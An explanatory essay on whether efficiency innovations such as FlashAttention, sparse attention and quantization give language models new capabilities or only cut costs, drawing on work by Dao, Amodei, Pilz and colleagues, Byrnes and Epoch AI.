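# Efficiency innovations that gave AI models new capabilities

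## What efficiency and capability mean for a language model

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and predicts how it continues. Developers can improve one by using more computation, or by finding a method that gets the same result from less. Methods of the second kind are called efficiency innovations, and people usually describe them by what they save, such as days of training or cents per answer. But some of them came shortly before models that could do something new. One example is FlashAttention, a faster program for one step inside a language model. In its summary, *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reported both shorter training times and "entirely new capabilities". Whether that description fits depends on what "efficiency" and "capability" mean, and defining them requires knowing roughly what a language model computes and what resources the computation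 takes.

### Tokens, parameters and FLOPs

Before text reaches the model, a small program cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the list of tokens to compute a probability for every token that might come next. To write an answer, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the list and runs the model again. A model's context window is the longest list of tokens it can process at once.

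The parameters are the numbers that the model multiplies with its input, and large models have billions of them. During training, developers set these numbers by running the model over a lot of text, measuring how badly it predicted each next token, and shifting every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Inference means using the trained model, with its parameters fixed.

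The usual unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Running a model on one token costs about 2 FLOPs per parameter, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, builds his estimates of serving costs on that figure. Training costs about three times as much. After the forward pass, which makes the prediction, a backward pass works out how the error depends on each layer's inputs and on each parameter, and *MoRE* (2026) counts another 2 FLOPs for each of those two jobs. This gives a rule of thumb:

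training FLOPs ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The rule uses only active parameters because mixture-of-experts models store many parallel sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) describes a small model with 627 million parameters, 230 million of them active. The estimate leaves out 77 million active parameters that only translate tokens into numbers, which leaves 153 million. With 20 billion training tokens, the rule gives 6 × 153 million × 20 billion, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second, according to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*. At that rate, one chip would take a little over five hours. Real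 runs take longer, since the H100 usually reaches only 80 to 85% of its claimed peak.

### Attention and its quadratic cost

The rule of thumb leaves out one part of the computation, which grows with the length of the text. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a step called attention lets each token draw information from other tokens. In the three-token text "the dog barked", the model computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. To update "barked", it multiplies that token's query with each of the three keys and gets three scores, say 0 for "the", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "barked" itself. A formula called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, here about 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The model then averages the three values using those weights. Most of the result comes from "dog", so later steps can use the fact that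 it was a dog that barked.

Each token goes through the same comparison, so three tokens need a table of 3 × 3 scores and n tokens need n × n. Language models blank out nearly half of the table because a token may not draw on tokens that come after it, but doubling the length of the text still roughly quadruples the number of scores. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) estimates this part of the computation at 4 × s² × d FLOPs per layer in the forward pass, where s is the number of tokens and d is the length of the list that represents each one. For short texts, this term is small enough that Erdil's simplest model omits it.

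The table of scores is large for long texts. A text of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel, gives 10 billion scores, which take up 20 gigabytes at two bytes each. GPT-2 medium, an OpenAI model from 2019, would need 16 such tables in every layer.

### Why more arithmetic can take less time

Where those gigabytes sit matters as much as how many there are. A GPU, the kind of chip that runs most language models, has two main levels of memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is large and holds the model and its working data. On-chip memory (SRAM) is tiny and fast, and sits next to the arithmetic units. On Nvidia's A100, the chip used in most of the experiments by Dao and colleagues, HBM holds 40 to 80 gigabytes and delivers 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. SRAM totals about 20 megabytes across the chip and delivers about 19 terabytes per second. Data must move from HBM to the chip before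 arithmetic can start, and results that do not fit on the chip must move back.

Since a chip can usually move data and calculate at the same time, an operation takes roughly as long as the slower of the two. It is compute-bound if the arithmetic takes longer and memory-bound if moving the data does. Which one applies depends on the operation's arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOPs it performs per byte moved. An H100 needs about 300 FLOPs per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. Multiplying two long lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results takes about half a FLOP per byte. ATPESC's *Tools Roofline* (2026), a set of slides from a supercomputing course, gives the maximum attainable speed as the smaller of the chip's peak speed and arithmetic intensity times bandwidth. For the two lists, that is less than 0.2% of the H100's peak, and faster arithmetic would not increase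 their speed.

Text generation has the same problem on a larger scale. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 8 billion parameters of two bytes each. By Erdil's formula, an H100 takes about 4.8 milliseconds to read these parameters from memory and about 0.016 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. If the texts are short, the chip can therefore handle nearly 300 requests together in the time that one would take. This cuts the cost per token almost 300-fold without reducing the arithmetic done for each token.

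A program can even do more FLOPs and finish sooner. Dao and colleagues timed attention in GPT-2 medium on texts of 1,024 tokens. The standard program did 66.6 billion FLOPs, moved 40.3 gigabytes to and from HBM and took 41.7 milliseconds. FlashAttention recalculated some intermediate results instead of storing them and reading them back. It did 75.2 billion FLOPs, moved 4.4 gigabytes and took 7.3 milliseconds. It did 13% more arithmetic but ran more than five times faster, mostly because it moved less data. At the A100's bandwidth, 40.3 gigabytes take at least 20 milliseconds to move. Anyone who calls a method "more efficient" should therefore say whether it saves FLOPs or wall-clock time, the time the computation takes on real hardware.

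### Two senses of capability

Efficiency has a workable definition. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) defines an algorithm's efficiency as the amount of compute it needs to reach a given level of performance. Capability is harder to define, because people use the word in two senses and rarely say which they mean.

In one sense, a model's capabilities belong to the function it computes. The architecture and parameters together define a mathematical function from lists of tokens to probabilities, and that function is the same whether it is computed on a fast chip, on a slow chip or by hand. People who claim that GPT-4 can pass a bar exam don't normally say which chips it ran on. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines capability in roughly this way, as a measurable behaviour whose average score stays well above a baseline despite small changes of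 wording. The definition doesn't include how much computation the behaviour takes. The paper also separates latent capabilities, which the right prompt or a small change to the model's internal state can bring out, from absent ones, which require further training.

In the other sense, a capability is a task that a model can do reliably within a stated budget of time, memory or money. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the probability that a model solves them under a computational budget. It counts tasks above a threshold as capabilities and tasks with a probability near zero as out of reach. The model sometimes solves the tasks in between by luck.

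The two senses often agree, but not always. Suppose a model would summarize a 100,000-token legal file correctly, but the attention tables do not fit in any machine its owner has. The model can summarize the file if we judge it by its function, but not if we judge it by the owner's budget, at least until someone buys more memory or writes a better attention program. The budget sense is probably closer to what users care about. Its drawback is that a model's capabilities then depend on things outside the model, such as the rental price of a chip, so a claim about what a model can do means little without a stated budget.

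In the function sense, a finished model's capabilities don't depend on the resources needed to run it. But developers obtain the function by training, which has a limited budget. A faster training program changes which models they can produce within that budget, though it doesn't change the function any given model computes. Much of the disagreement about efficiency innovations is about whether that counts as a new capability.

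### Exact optimizations and changes to the function

An exact optimization computes the same mathematical function faster or with less memory. The results can differ only in the last digits, because the order of additions affects how computers round. FlashAttention is exact. When Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 small with it, the model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 18.2, the same as with the two standard programs. Training took 2.7 days with FlashAttention, compared with 4.7 and 9.5 days with the standard programs.

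Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He treats "mathematically equivalent" rewrites such as FlashAttention separately because developers can check whether they do harm without training a large model. The trained model would come out the same, so a few passes on enough hardware are sufficient. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible compute to develop.

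Exactness also limits how much an optimization can save. FlashAttention avoids storing the full table of scores, so its memory use grows only in proportion to the text's length, but it still has to calculate every score. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out that the number of FLOPs still grows with the square of the length and can become the main obstacle again for long enough texts.

Further efficiency gains require changing the function. Sparse attention, for instance, lets each token draw on only some of the earlier ones. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the number of tokens each one draws on grows with the square root of the text's length. For 10,000 tokens, this version computes on the order of a million attention scores, compared with 100 million for full attention. This changes the output, and only a test can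 show whether it is worse.

*EfficientLLM* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of storing a finished model's parameters in 4 bits each instead of the usual 16. Memory use fell by a factor of up to 3.9, and average test scores dropped by 3 to 5%. In the same study, mixture-of-experts models used fewer FLOPs and scored higher than dense models, but needed 40% more memory. Changing the function a model computes can thus save resources and improve the model at once, which makes it hard to say how much of the benefit is efficiency.

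### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers have a common yardstick for such cases. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed to express any improvement as the extra training compute that would have had the same effect. They called the result the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG. One trains a model with compute C, applies the improvement and measures the performance. Then one estimates the compute C′ that would reach the same performance without the improvement. The gain is C′ / C. With invented numbers:

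- With the new method, 1 × 10²¹ FLOPs of training give a score of 70%.
- With the old method, the same score takes 5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, so the gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues intended the ratio for techniques that developers apply after the main training run, and Sanderson and colleagues use it for training methods and architectures. The ratio is a rough measure because it depends on the test. For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of more than 3,900 on instruction following and none on many other language tests. The gain can also depend on the amount of compute, so Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat it as a function of compute rather than a single number.

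The measure fits exact optimizations least well. It counts FLOPs, so a program that does the same arithmetic in a fifth of the time has a gain of 1, and FlashAttention, which does extra arithmetic, would have a gain slightly below 1. In practice, people apply the definition loosely. Sanderson and colleagues calculate a gain of 4.8 for sparse attention by multiplying a saving in parameters by a saving in time per training step, which arguably counts the benefit of the smaller model twice.

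The ratio is undefined if the old method runs out of memory or does no better than guessing, however much compute its users can find, because there is then no C′ to divide by C. If a speedup lets a model do what no model did before, is it an efficiency gain, a capability gain or both?

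## The view that a large enough speedup is a new capability

On this view, a large enough speedup is both an efficiency gain and a new capability. This is true almost by definition in the budget sense of capability, since a faster program lets its users do more within the same limits. It may also be true in the function sense. Developers want the best model they can train with a fixed amount of money, so when training gets cheaper they train a stronger model, which may do things that no earlier model could.

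People who hold this view often don't separate gains in capability from gains in efficiency. The research institute Epoch AI, on its efficiency tracking page *AI software progress*, says in a single sentence that better algorithms, data and training techniques raise what AI systems can do and let models reach the same capabilities with less computation. The claim that FlashAttention brought "entirely new capabilities" treats the two gains similarly. Whether this is fair depends a lot on what developers do with the money they save.

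### Compute multipliers

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for this view in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. DeepSeek had just released models that came close to the best American ones at lower cost. Amodei argued that AI companies would buy more chips, whereas many commentators had concluded that they would need fewer. He started from scaling laws, the finding that models improve smoothly as developers train them with more compute. To illustrate, he supposed that a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%.

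Amodei calls an innovation that shifts this curve a compute multiplier. With a multiplier of 2, a developer gets the 40% model for $5 million instead of $10 million, and the 60% model for $50 million instead of $100 million. A compute multiplier is close to the compute-equivalent gain, but it also counts faster programs such as FlashAttention. He says every leading company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and very occasionally about 10.

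Amodei thinks a developer with $10 million would rarely use a twofold efficiency gain to save half of it, because a smarter model is worth so much that "the gains in cost efficiency end up entirely devoted to training smarter models". His invented figures fit a rule in which each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points. A twofold efficiency gain works like a doubled budget, so it adds 20 × log₁₀ 2, or about 6 points. A developer who still spends $10 million goes from 40% to 46%, and one who spends $100 million goes from 60% to 66%.

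In 2025 Amodei guessed that all such improvements together came to a factor of about 4 per year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a wider range, from a factor of several per year to possibly ten or more, and notes that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. It also suggests that better data may account for most of the gain. That would weaken the case for crediting speedups, because cleaner data lowers the cost of training without making any computation faster.

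### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown turned the same idea into a small formal model in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. A developer invests i dollars. Hardware prices determine how many operations that buys, written f_h(i), and the quality of the algorithms determines what performance p comes out:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

If chips get cheaper or algorithms get better, the whole curve of performance against investment shifts, and the shift can be measured along either axis. Along the investment axis, a given level of performance takes less money to reach, so more developers can reach it, which is the access effect. Along the performance axis, a given amount of money buys more performance, which is the performance effect.

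The paper distinguishes performance from capability. Performance is measured directly, for example as the error in predicting the next word, and it rises smoothly. A capability is a kind of problem that the model can solve in the real world, and it may appear fairly abruptly once performance passes some threshold. The paper gives three-digit addition as an example but notes that most thresholds are gradual. It then uses a hypothetical "Capability X" to examine who gets a capability and when.

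Suppose, using Amodei's figures, that efficiency improves fourfold each year, which adds about 12 points to the score at every budget. Suppose also that nobody changes how much they spend and that Capability X appears at a score of 70%.

| Year | $1 million | $10 million | $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | 32% | 52% | 72% |
| 2 | 44% | 64% | 84% |
| 3 | 56% | 76% | 96% |
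| 4 | 68% | 88% | 100% |
| 5 | 80% | 100% | 100% |

At the start, nobody has Capability X. The richest developer reaches it in year 1, the middle one in year 3 and the poorest in year 5. The first year's improvements gave the richest developer something new, while five years of improvements gave the poorest a cheaper version of something four years old. The same innovations can therefore look like a new capability or a price cut, depending on the developer's budget. The view that a large enough speedup is a new capability is about the developer with the largest budget.

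In year 4, the richest developer solves every task and the others start to catch up. Pilz, Heim and Brown call this a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for instance, have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so further efficiency gains there mostly help latecomers.

The model assumes that budgets stay constant, that every developer has equal access to every improvement, and that developers use only the models they train themselves. None of these assumptions holds for real developers. The richest have raised their budgets faster than the rest and keep some of their methods secret, which widens their lead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and notes that an improvement available to everyone leaves a tenfold gap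 unchanged. The main exception it finds is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation mostly helps developers who are behind, and may narrow the gap several-fold.

DeepSeek-V3 is a real case of the access effect. DeepSeek trained it on about 2,000 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. In an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Heim and Huang wrote that other companies would probably use the same gains to build more powerful systems on larger clusters, and Amodei predicted the same. That prediction is reasonable, but the DeepSeek release by itself was evidence only for the access effect.

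### Whether savings lead to more spending

After DeepSeek's releases, Epoch AI published an essay that compares the historical record with the claim that companies spend more as training gets cheaper. The essay is part of a series of commentary by individual writers, which Epoch AI says doesn't necessarily represent the institute's views.

The essay rejects the Jevons paradox, which supporters of the claim often cite, as a weak analogy. The paradox is that people sometimes use more of a resource when they can use it more efficiently. This has often happened with water, but better fuel economy in cars has mostly just saved money. The effect for AI depends on how easily it can replace other things that companies pay for, above all human labour. If it replaces them easily, a lower price shifts spending from those things to AI, and total spending on AI rises. If it doesn't, companies keep the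 savings.

The cost of a computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers grew from a negligible share of GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, then shrank after the dot-com crash. The essay attributes the decline to consumer markets becoming saturated, much as few people want a second smartphone.

AI spending has so far only gone up. By the essay's figures, the compute needed for a given level of pre-training performance has fallen by about a factor of three each year, while spending on compute has grown more than a thousandfold during the deep learning era. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in February 2026 that capital spending by hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, had quadrupled since GPT-4's release. These numbers show that efficiency doesn't always reduce spending. They are weaker evidence that efficiency caused the increase, since investors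 might have put as much money into AI if algorithms had improved more slowly. By the essay's own account, spending would fall if AI stalled at roughly the level of existing chatbots.

Developers also have limited money. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic's spending plans were more cautious than those of the hyperscalers because, according to Amodei, even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company. But the view can hold even if spending doesn't rise, as long as developers don't cut their budgets as fast as costs fall. In the example above, a developer who responded to a twofold gain by cutting a $10 million budget to $7.5 million would still go from 40% to about 43.5%.

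An efficiency innovation that helps only small models can't advance the frontier, however much money it saves. According to the Epoch AI essay, DeepSeek-V3's main innovations, including a new form of attention, should improve even the largest training runs. Distillation, by contrast, mostly widens access to existing capabilities.

### The hardware lottery

In the cases above, developers already know which method they want to scale up, but speed also affects which methods they try. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even though other ideas may be just as good.

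Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers invented backpropagation, the method behind the backward pass, in the 1960s and reinvented it in the 1970s and 1980s. Convolutional networks, a design for recognizing images, date from the 1980s. Yet most of the field took about three more decades to accept deep networks as a promising direction. Hooker attributes much of the delay to hardware. Ordinary processors executed instructions one at a time and fetched data through a single channel to memory. Neural networks mostly multiply big tables of numbers, which used up that channel's capacity and made it impractical to train a network with many layers. Meanwhile, the popular programming languages Lisp and Prolog suited symbolic AI, in which programmers write facts and rules for a machine to apply.

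In the 2000s, researchers began to train neural networks on GPUs, graphics and video game chips that do many simple multiplications at once. Networks got deeper, and their scores on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, jumped in 2011, 2012 and 2015.

This is probably the best historical support for the view. Most researchers had set the approach aside and few were looking for what it could do, so the faster chips did more than cut the price of a known capability. Speedups can also lead to discoveries on a smaller scale inside a company. According to Epoch AI, most of the compute that AI developers buy goes to experiments, so a speedup lets them test more ideas as well as train larger models.

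Capabilities can also go unnoticed when a method runs slowly on current hardware. Hooker describes capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to better handle rotated objects and the way parts fit together. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs, which are designed for multiplying matrices, so it's expensive to find out how good they would be at scale. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar worry about text diffusion, a way of generating text that developers may neglect because current chips are better suited to transformers.

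*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also shape the design of hardware, for instance by writing algorithms for chips that don't exist yet, which creates a market for those chips. Hooker concedes that it's hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. If the losing ideas were as good as the winner, one of them might have led to the same capabilities on chips that suited it, so those capabilities may not have depended on that particular speedup.

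### What would count as evidence

A case supports this view only if no one could have achieved the capability before the speedup, even with the largest budget available at the time. The speedup must also be what made the capability possible, rather than a bigger budget or another idea from the same years.

Many impressive speedups fail the first requirement. In 2012, researchers at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats, and a year later another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. Hooker calls this a striking jump in efficiency, but Google had already done the task, so the speedup was an access effect. So was the drop in the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, which Pilz, Heim and Brown put at over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

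GPT-4 is a better candidate. The same authors credit it with previously unknown capabilities in mathematical reasoning and coding, and put its reported training cost at up to $100 million. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year after GPT-3 came out in 2020, training an equally good model in 2023 with 2020 methods would have taken 27 times as much compute and cost about $2.7 billion. This is a crude estimate, but it's hard to imagine a company risking that much on one training run in 2023. So the capabilities were plausibly out of reach without the efficiency gains.

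The second requirement is harder to meet. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million, so OpenAI also spent up to about twenty times as much on GPT-4, and the better algorithms would not have been enough without that money. The factor of 27 may also have come from several innovations. Thirteen innovations that each cut the cost by a factor of 1.2 would together cut it by a factor of more than 10, yet removing any one of them would raise the cost by only a fifth. The view is therefore easier to defend for efficiency progress as a whole than for a single method, whose speedup has to be large enough on its own to cross the threshold.

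A model that is "out of reach" may not stay so for long, because training budgets grow. In January 2025, Amodei wrote about companies that would soon train multi-billion-dollar models. At that level of spending, a developer could have afforded to train GPT-4 with the methods of 2020, though a few years later than it was actually trained.

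## The view that efficiency changes the price, not what is possible

By the rough estimate above, training GPT-4 in 2023 with the methods of 2020 would have cost $2.7 billion. People who think efficiency changes only the price would say that a richer developer could have paid this, and a more patient one could have waited for cheaper chips. On their view, efficiency affects who gets a capability and when, but not whether anyone can have it.

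The argument is strongest for exact optimizations. A developer without FlashAttention could have trained an equally good GPT-2 small by waiting about another week. Memory limits don't change this in principle, because if a table of scores doesn't fit on the chip, the developer can store it on a slow disk and read it back in pieces. With enough storage and time, the old program always produces the same result as the optimized one.

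### Byrnes's five kinds of progress

Much of the material for this view comes from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who revised his post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* heavily in February 2026. Byrnes doesn't claim that efficiency never adds capabilities. He argues that people overestimate how fast training has become more efficient, and he warns that he wrote the post quickly and has never trained a large language model. He sorts progress into five kinds:

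| Kind of progress | Examples | Byrnes's estimate of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | Transformer, mixture-of-experts | Large for the transformer, then probably less than 10-fold in total since 2018 |
| Unlockers of long context | Multi-query attention | Probably very important, but he has no figure |
| Optimizations | FlashAttention, splitting work across chips, using fewer bits per number | Perhaps 20-fold over a careless first version, or 3-fold over one that engineers have worked on for months |
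| Data | Text written by experts, distillation | Important, but he has no overall figure |
| Changes not measurable as efficiency | Training models to reason at length, giving them tools | None given |

### The ceiling on optimizations

Byrnes's main argument is that the gains from optimizations are limited. Utilization, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a program actually reaches, can't exceed 100%, and a number can't take up less than 1 bit. A training run at 40% utilization can therefore become at most 2.5 times as fast on the same chips, unless it does less arithmetic. Going from 16 bits per number to 1 cuts memory use by at most a factor of 16. Byrnes accepts that individual optimizations can bring large gains, and mentions that FlashAttention made some training setups about three times as fast. But he doesn't believe these gains can add up to a factor of 10 after two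 years, 100 after four and 1,000 after six.

A commenter on the post listed utilization figures for large training projects: 30% for Megatron-LM in 2019, 46% for PaLM in 2022, 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 39% for Llama 4 in 2025. The commenter said an AI model had written most of the comment, so the list should be read with some caution. The 2019 figure was for a single chip and the 2025 figure was for 32,000. Larger clusters lose more time to communication, so engineers had to keep optimizing just to hold utilization steady.

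The ceiling is a tight limit only if utilization is already fairly high. The largest possible speedup is 1 divided by utilization, which is 2.5 times at 40% but 1,000 times at 0.1%. By Byrnes's own account, the original transformer's memory demands pushed utilization to nearly zero on long texts. So the ceiling argument is weak for long contexts, where people most often claim that a speedup created a new capability.

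Software progress as a whole may also have a much higher limit. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guess that when AI systems can fully automate AI research, training could still become 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times as efficient. Their guess includes gains from better data and new learning algorithms, and they identify it as one of their shakiest assumptions.

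### Counting the same gain twice

Byrnes also suspects that Amodei's estimate of a fourfold gain per year counts some improvements twice. Suppose a company trains on 1,000 chips at 60% utilization and buys 1,000 more. The bigger cluster has communication problems, so utilization falls to 40% until engineers rewrite the software and bring it back to 60%. The company now does twice as much useful arithmetic as it did with 1,000 chips. But someone who credits the engineers with a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, and multiplies that by the twofold growth in chips, would count a threefold increase.

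Analysts can make the same mistake with new chips. If a chip is faster at arithmetic on numbers with fewer bits, and staff adapt the training method to use it, the cost of training might fall by a factor of 1.3. An analyst could count that gain twice, once under hardware and once under algorithms.

This is a guess about how Amodei calculated his estimate, and Byrnes says he is still confused by it. The engineers' work is also just as necessary after the total is corrected. Without that work, the second thousand chips would have increased the company's useful arithmetic by only a third. Double counting is a good reason to distrust the yearly multiplier, but it doesn't show whether a particular optimization made a model possible.

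### The cost of matching GPT-2

To check his categories, Byrnes applies them to a real fall in price. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours. At $8 per chip-hour, that cost about $43,000. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later reported that nanochat, a small open model, matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after about three hours of training on eight H100s, which cost $73. That is a 600-fold drop in seven years, or a halving about every nine months. Byrnes suggests that it might break down like this:

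6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (optimizations) × 8 (data) = 600

On a logarithmic scale, optimizations account for about 14% of the drop and data for about a third. GPT-2 learned from web pages linked on Reddit, while nanochat learned from a carefully selected set of educational pages. Byrnes only checked whether his categories could plausibly account for the total, which they can. He didn't measure any of the four factors separately.

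The example fits the price view well because it holds performance fixed at a level that OpenAI had already reached in 2019. It can therefore show only the access effect.

### Whether optimizations and unlockers are different things

Byrnes classifies FlashAttention as an optimization, which he describes as a change that wouldn't show up in a count of FLOPs. He classifies multi-query attention, which shrinks the stored data that a model rereads for each new token, as an unlocker of long context. But both methods fit both categories, since multi-query attention also mainly saves memory rather than FLOPs, and FlashAttention also removes a memory limit on long texts. A clearer difference is that FlashAttention is exact, whereas multi-query attention makes the model somewhat worse at a given context length, though later designs recovered most of that loss.

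Barnett marks 13 of the 36 innovations in his catalogue as mathematically equivalent to what they replaced:

| Category | Innovations | Mathematically equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 8 | 0 |
| Data and tokenization | 4 | 0 |
| Efficiencies | 7 | 4 |
| Scaling laws | 2 | 0 |
| Scaling training | 9 | 9 |
| Training | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 36 | 13 |

Three of the unmarked efficiencies are methods for calculating with 8-bit numbers, which Byrnes would count as optimizations. Two others are successors of multi-query attention. But Barnett does mark context parallelism, an exact method that divides a long text among many chips, and the paper he cites for it has "near-infinite context" in its title. An exact method can also make long contexts possible, so Byrnes's division doesn't separate changes in price from changes in what is possible.

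The best argument for the price view covers only the 13 exact innovations. For the other 23, the finished model may differ, and someone would have to show that the old methods could have produced an equally good one. The count doesn't measure how much each innovation mattered, and it leaves out everything developers do after pre-training, including training models to reason.

### Capabilities with no finite price

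The price view would fail for a capability that the old method couldn't reach with any amount of compute. The compute-equivalent gain would then be infinite. To see how this could happen, suppose that a model's test score rises by b points with each tenfold increase in training compute, and that a new method adds Δ points. Then:

gain = 10^(Δ/b)

Suppose a new method adds 20 points to a model's score. If tenfold compute adds 10 points with the old method, matching the new one takes 100 times the compute, so the gain is 100. If tenfold compute adds only 4 points, the gain is 100,000, and if it adds nothing, no finite amount of compute is enough. The new method is equally useful in all three cases, and the gain differs only because the old method improves at different rates with more compute.

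Davidson and colleagues thought some of their estimated gains were implausibly high and that the formula probably didn't fit. They studied Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM trained further on carefully cleaned scientific text. When Minerva also took a majority vote over many attempts, they estimated a gain of 1,200,000 on MATH, a benchmark of difficult maths problems, but only 6 on the easier problems of GSM8k. In a direct comparison, a small Minerva model beat a PaLM model that had taken about 67 times as much compute to train, which puts the gain at about 67 or more. An infinite gain would be even harder to establish by experiment, because researchers can only show that the old method failed at every budget they tried.

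Davidson and Houlden wrote in their post that AI progress could become more than 10 times faster, but not 30 times faster "absent a major paradigm shift". A reader objected in the comments that effective compute already covers any gain in capability, since it means the compute that the old paradigm would need for the same performance. The reader wondered whether that amount was meant to be infinite after a paradigm shift.

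In reply, Davidson imagined a paradigm in which each doubling of compute improves capabilities as much as a thousandfold increase does today. Ten times as much compute is about 3.3 doublings, so it would be worth about 1,000^3.3, or 10¹⁰, times as much compute in the old paradigm, which is a very large but finite gain. Within the new paradigm, progress might look like a modest improvement in efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues make a similar point about past progress, which can look exponential relative to one baseline algorithm and zero relative to another.

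No developer could buy 10¹⁰ times as much compute just by being rich. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) estimates that in a three-month run on H100s, training compute stops growing in proportion to the number of chips at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOPs, roughly a thousand times the usual estimate for GPT-4. The paper's limit rises to 3 × 10³³ FLOPs under a more optimistic rule for how many tokens a model can usefully process between updates of its parameters. The amount of compute a rich developer can buy therefore depends partly on the algorithm.

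If a "qualitative" change must have an infinite compute multiplier, no exact optimization qualifies, and neither does Davidson's imagined paradigm. This definition seems too strict, because it excludes a change even when the same capability would otherwise need ten billion times as much compute. It's more useful to call a change qualitative if no developer could afford the compute needed without it within a relevant period. The drawback is that whether a change qualifies then depends on the period chosen, since training budgets grow.

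The answer also depends on which parts of the old method stay fixed. No amount of training compute will let a model with a context window of 1,000 tokens compare the first and last chapters of a novel in a single pass. But if its developers lengthen the window and keep the rest of the design, they can probably give it this ability with enough memory and time.

Another commenter on Byrnes's post raised a harder case, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The commenter argued that this training made possible advanced maths and programming that had been far out of reach for GPT-3 and GPT-4, and wanted to count it as an efficiency gain because a small model with the training can match a larger one without it. One can calculate the price of matching the small model's results without the training when a larger model can do so, but nobody knows whether a finite price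 exists for tasks that no model without the training can do. Byrnes puts this training in his fifth category, among changes that aren't really quantifiable as efficiency. Setting such cases aside makes the claim that efficiency only changes the price nearly true by definition.

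## The view that what matters is whether a gain grows with scale

The third view, which comes from research on how fast AI algorithms improve, holds that whether an efficiency gain grows with scale matters more than whether people call the innovation an efficiency or a capability. Some methods save the same factor of compute in tiny and huge training runs, while others save little in a tiny run and a great deal in a huge one. The price view treats a gain as a reduction in compute, such as getting the same model with a fifth as much, but the size of that reduction can depend on how much compute a developer uses.

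### The gain as a function of compute

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reported a single compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 for the transformer, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Gundlach and colleagues instead treat the gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, the new method needs C / f(C) to reach the same level. The usual single number is the value of f at one point.

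*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organization Forethought in August 2026, describes two imaginary kinds of method. Both have a gain of 2 in a tiny training run of 10¹⁵ FLOPs. At 10²⁵ FLOPs, one still has a gain of 2 and the other has a gain of 1,000. On a graph of gain against compute, where each step along either axis is a factor of ten, the constant gain is a flat line. The growing gain, if it rises steadily, is a straight line that slopes upward through about 45 at 10²⁰ FLOPs.

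It takes only a small difference between two methods to produce that slope. Researchers often find that the avoidable part of a model's prediction error shrinks as a power of compute, say in proportion to C^(−a) with the old method and C^(−b) with the new one. Setting the two errors equal gives

f(C) = k × C^(1 − a/b)

where k is a constant. If a equals b, the gain is the same at every scale. To rise from 2 to 1,000 over ten factors of ten, the gain needs an exponent of about 0.27, so a/b is 0.73. With b = 0.1, for example, ten times as much compute removes about 21% of the avoidable error with the new method and about 15% with the old one.

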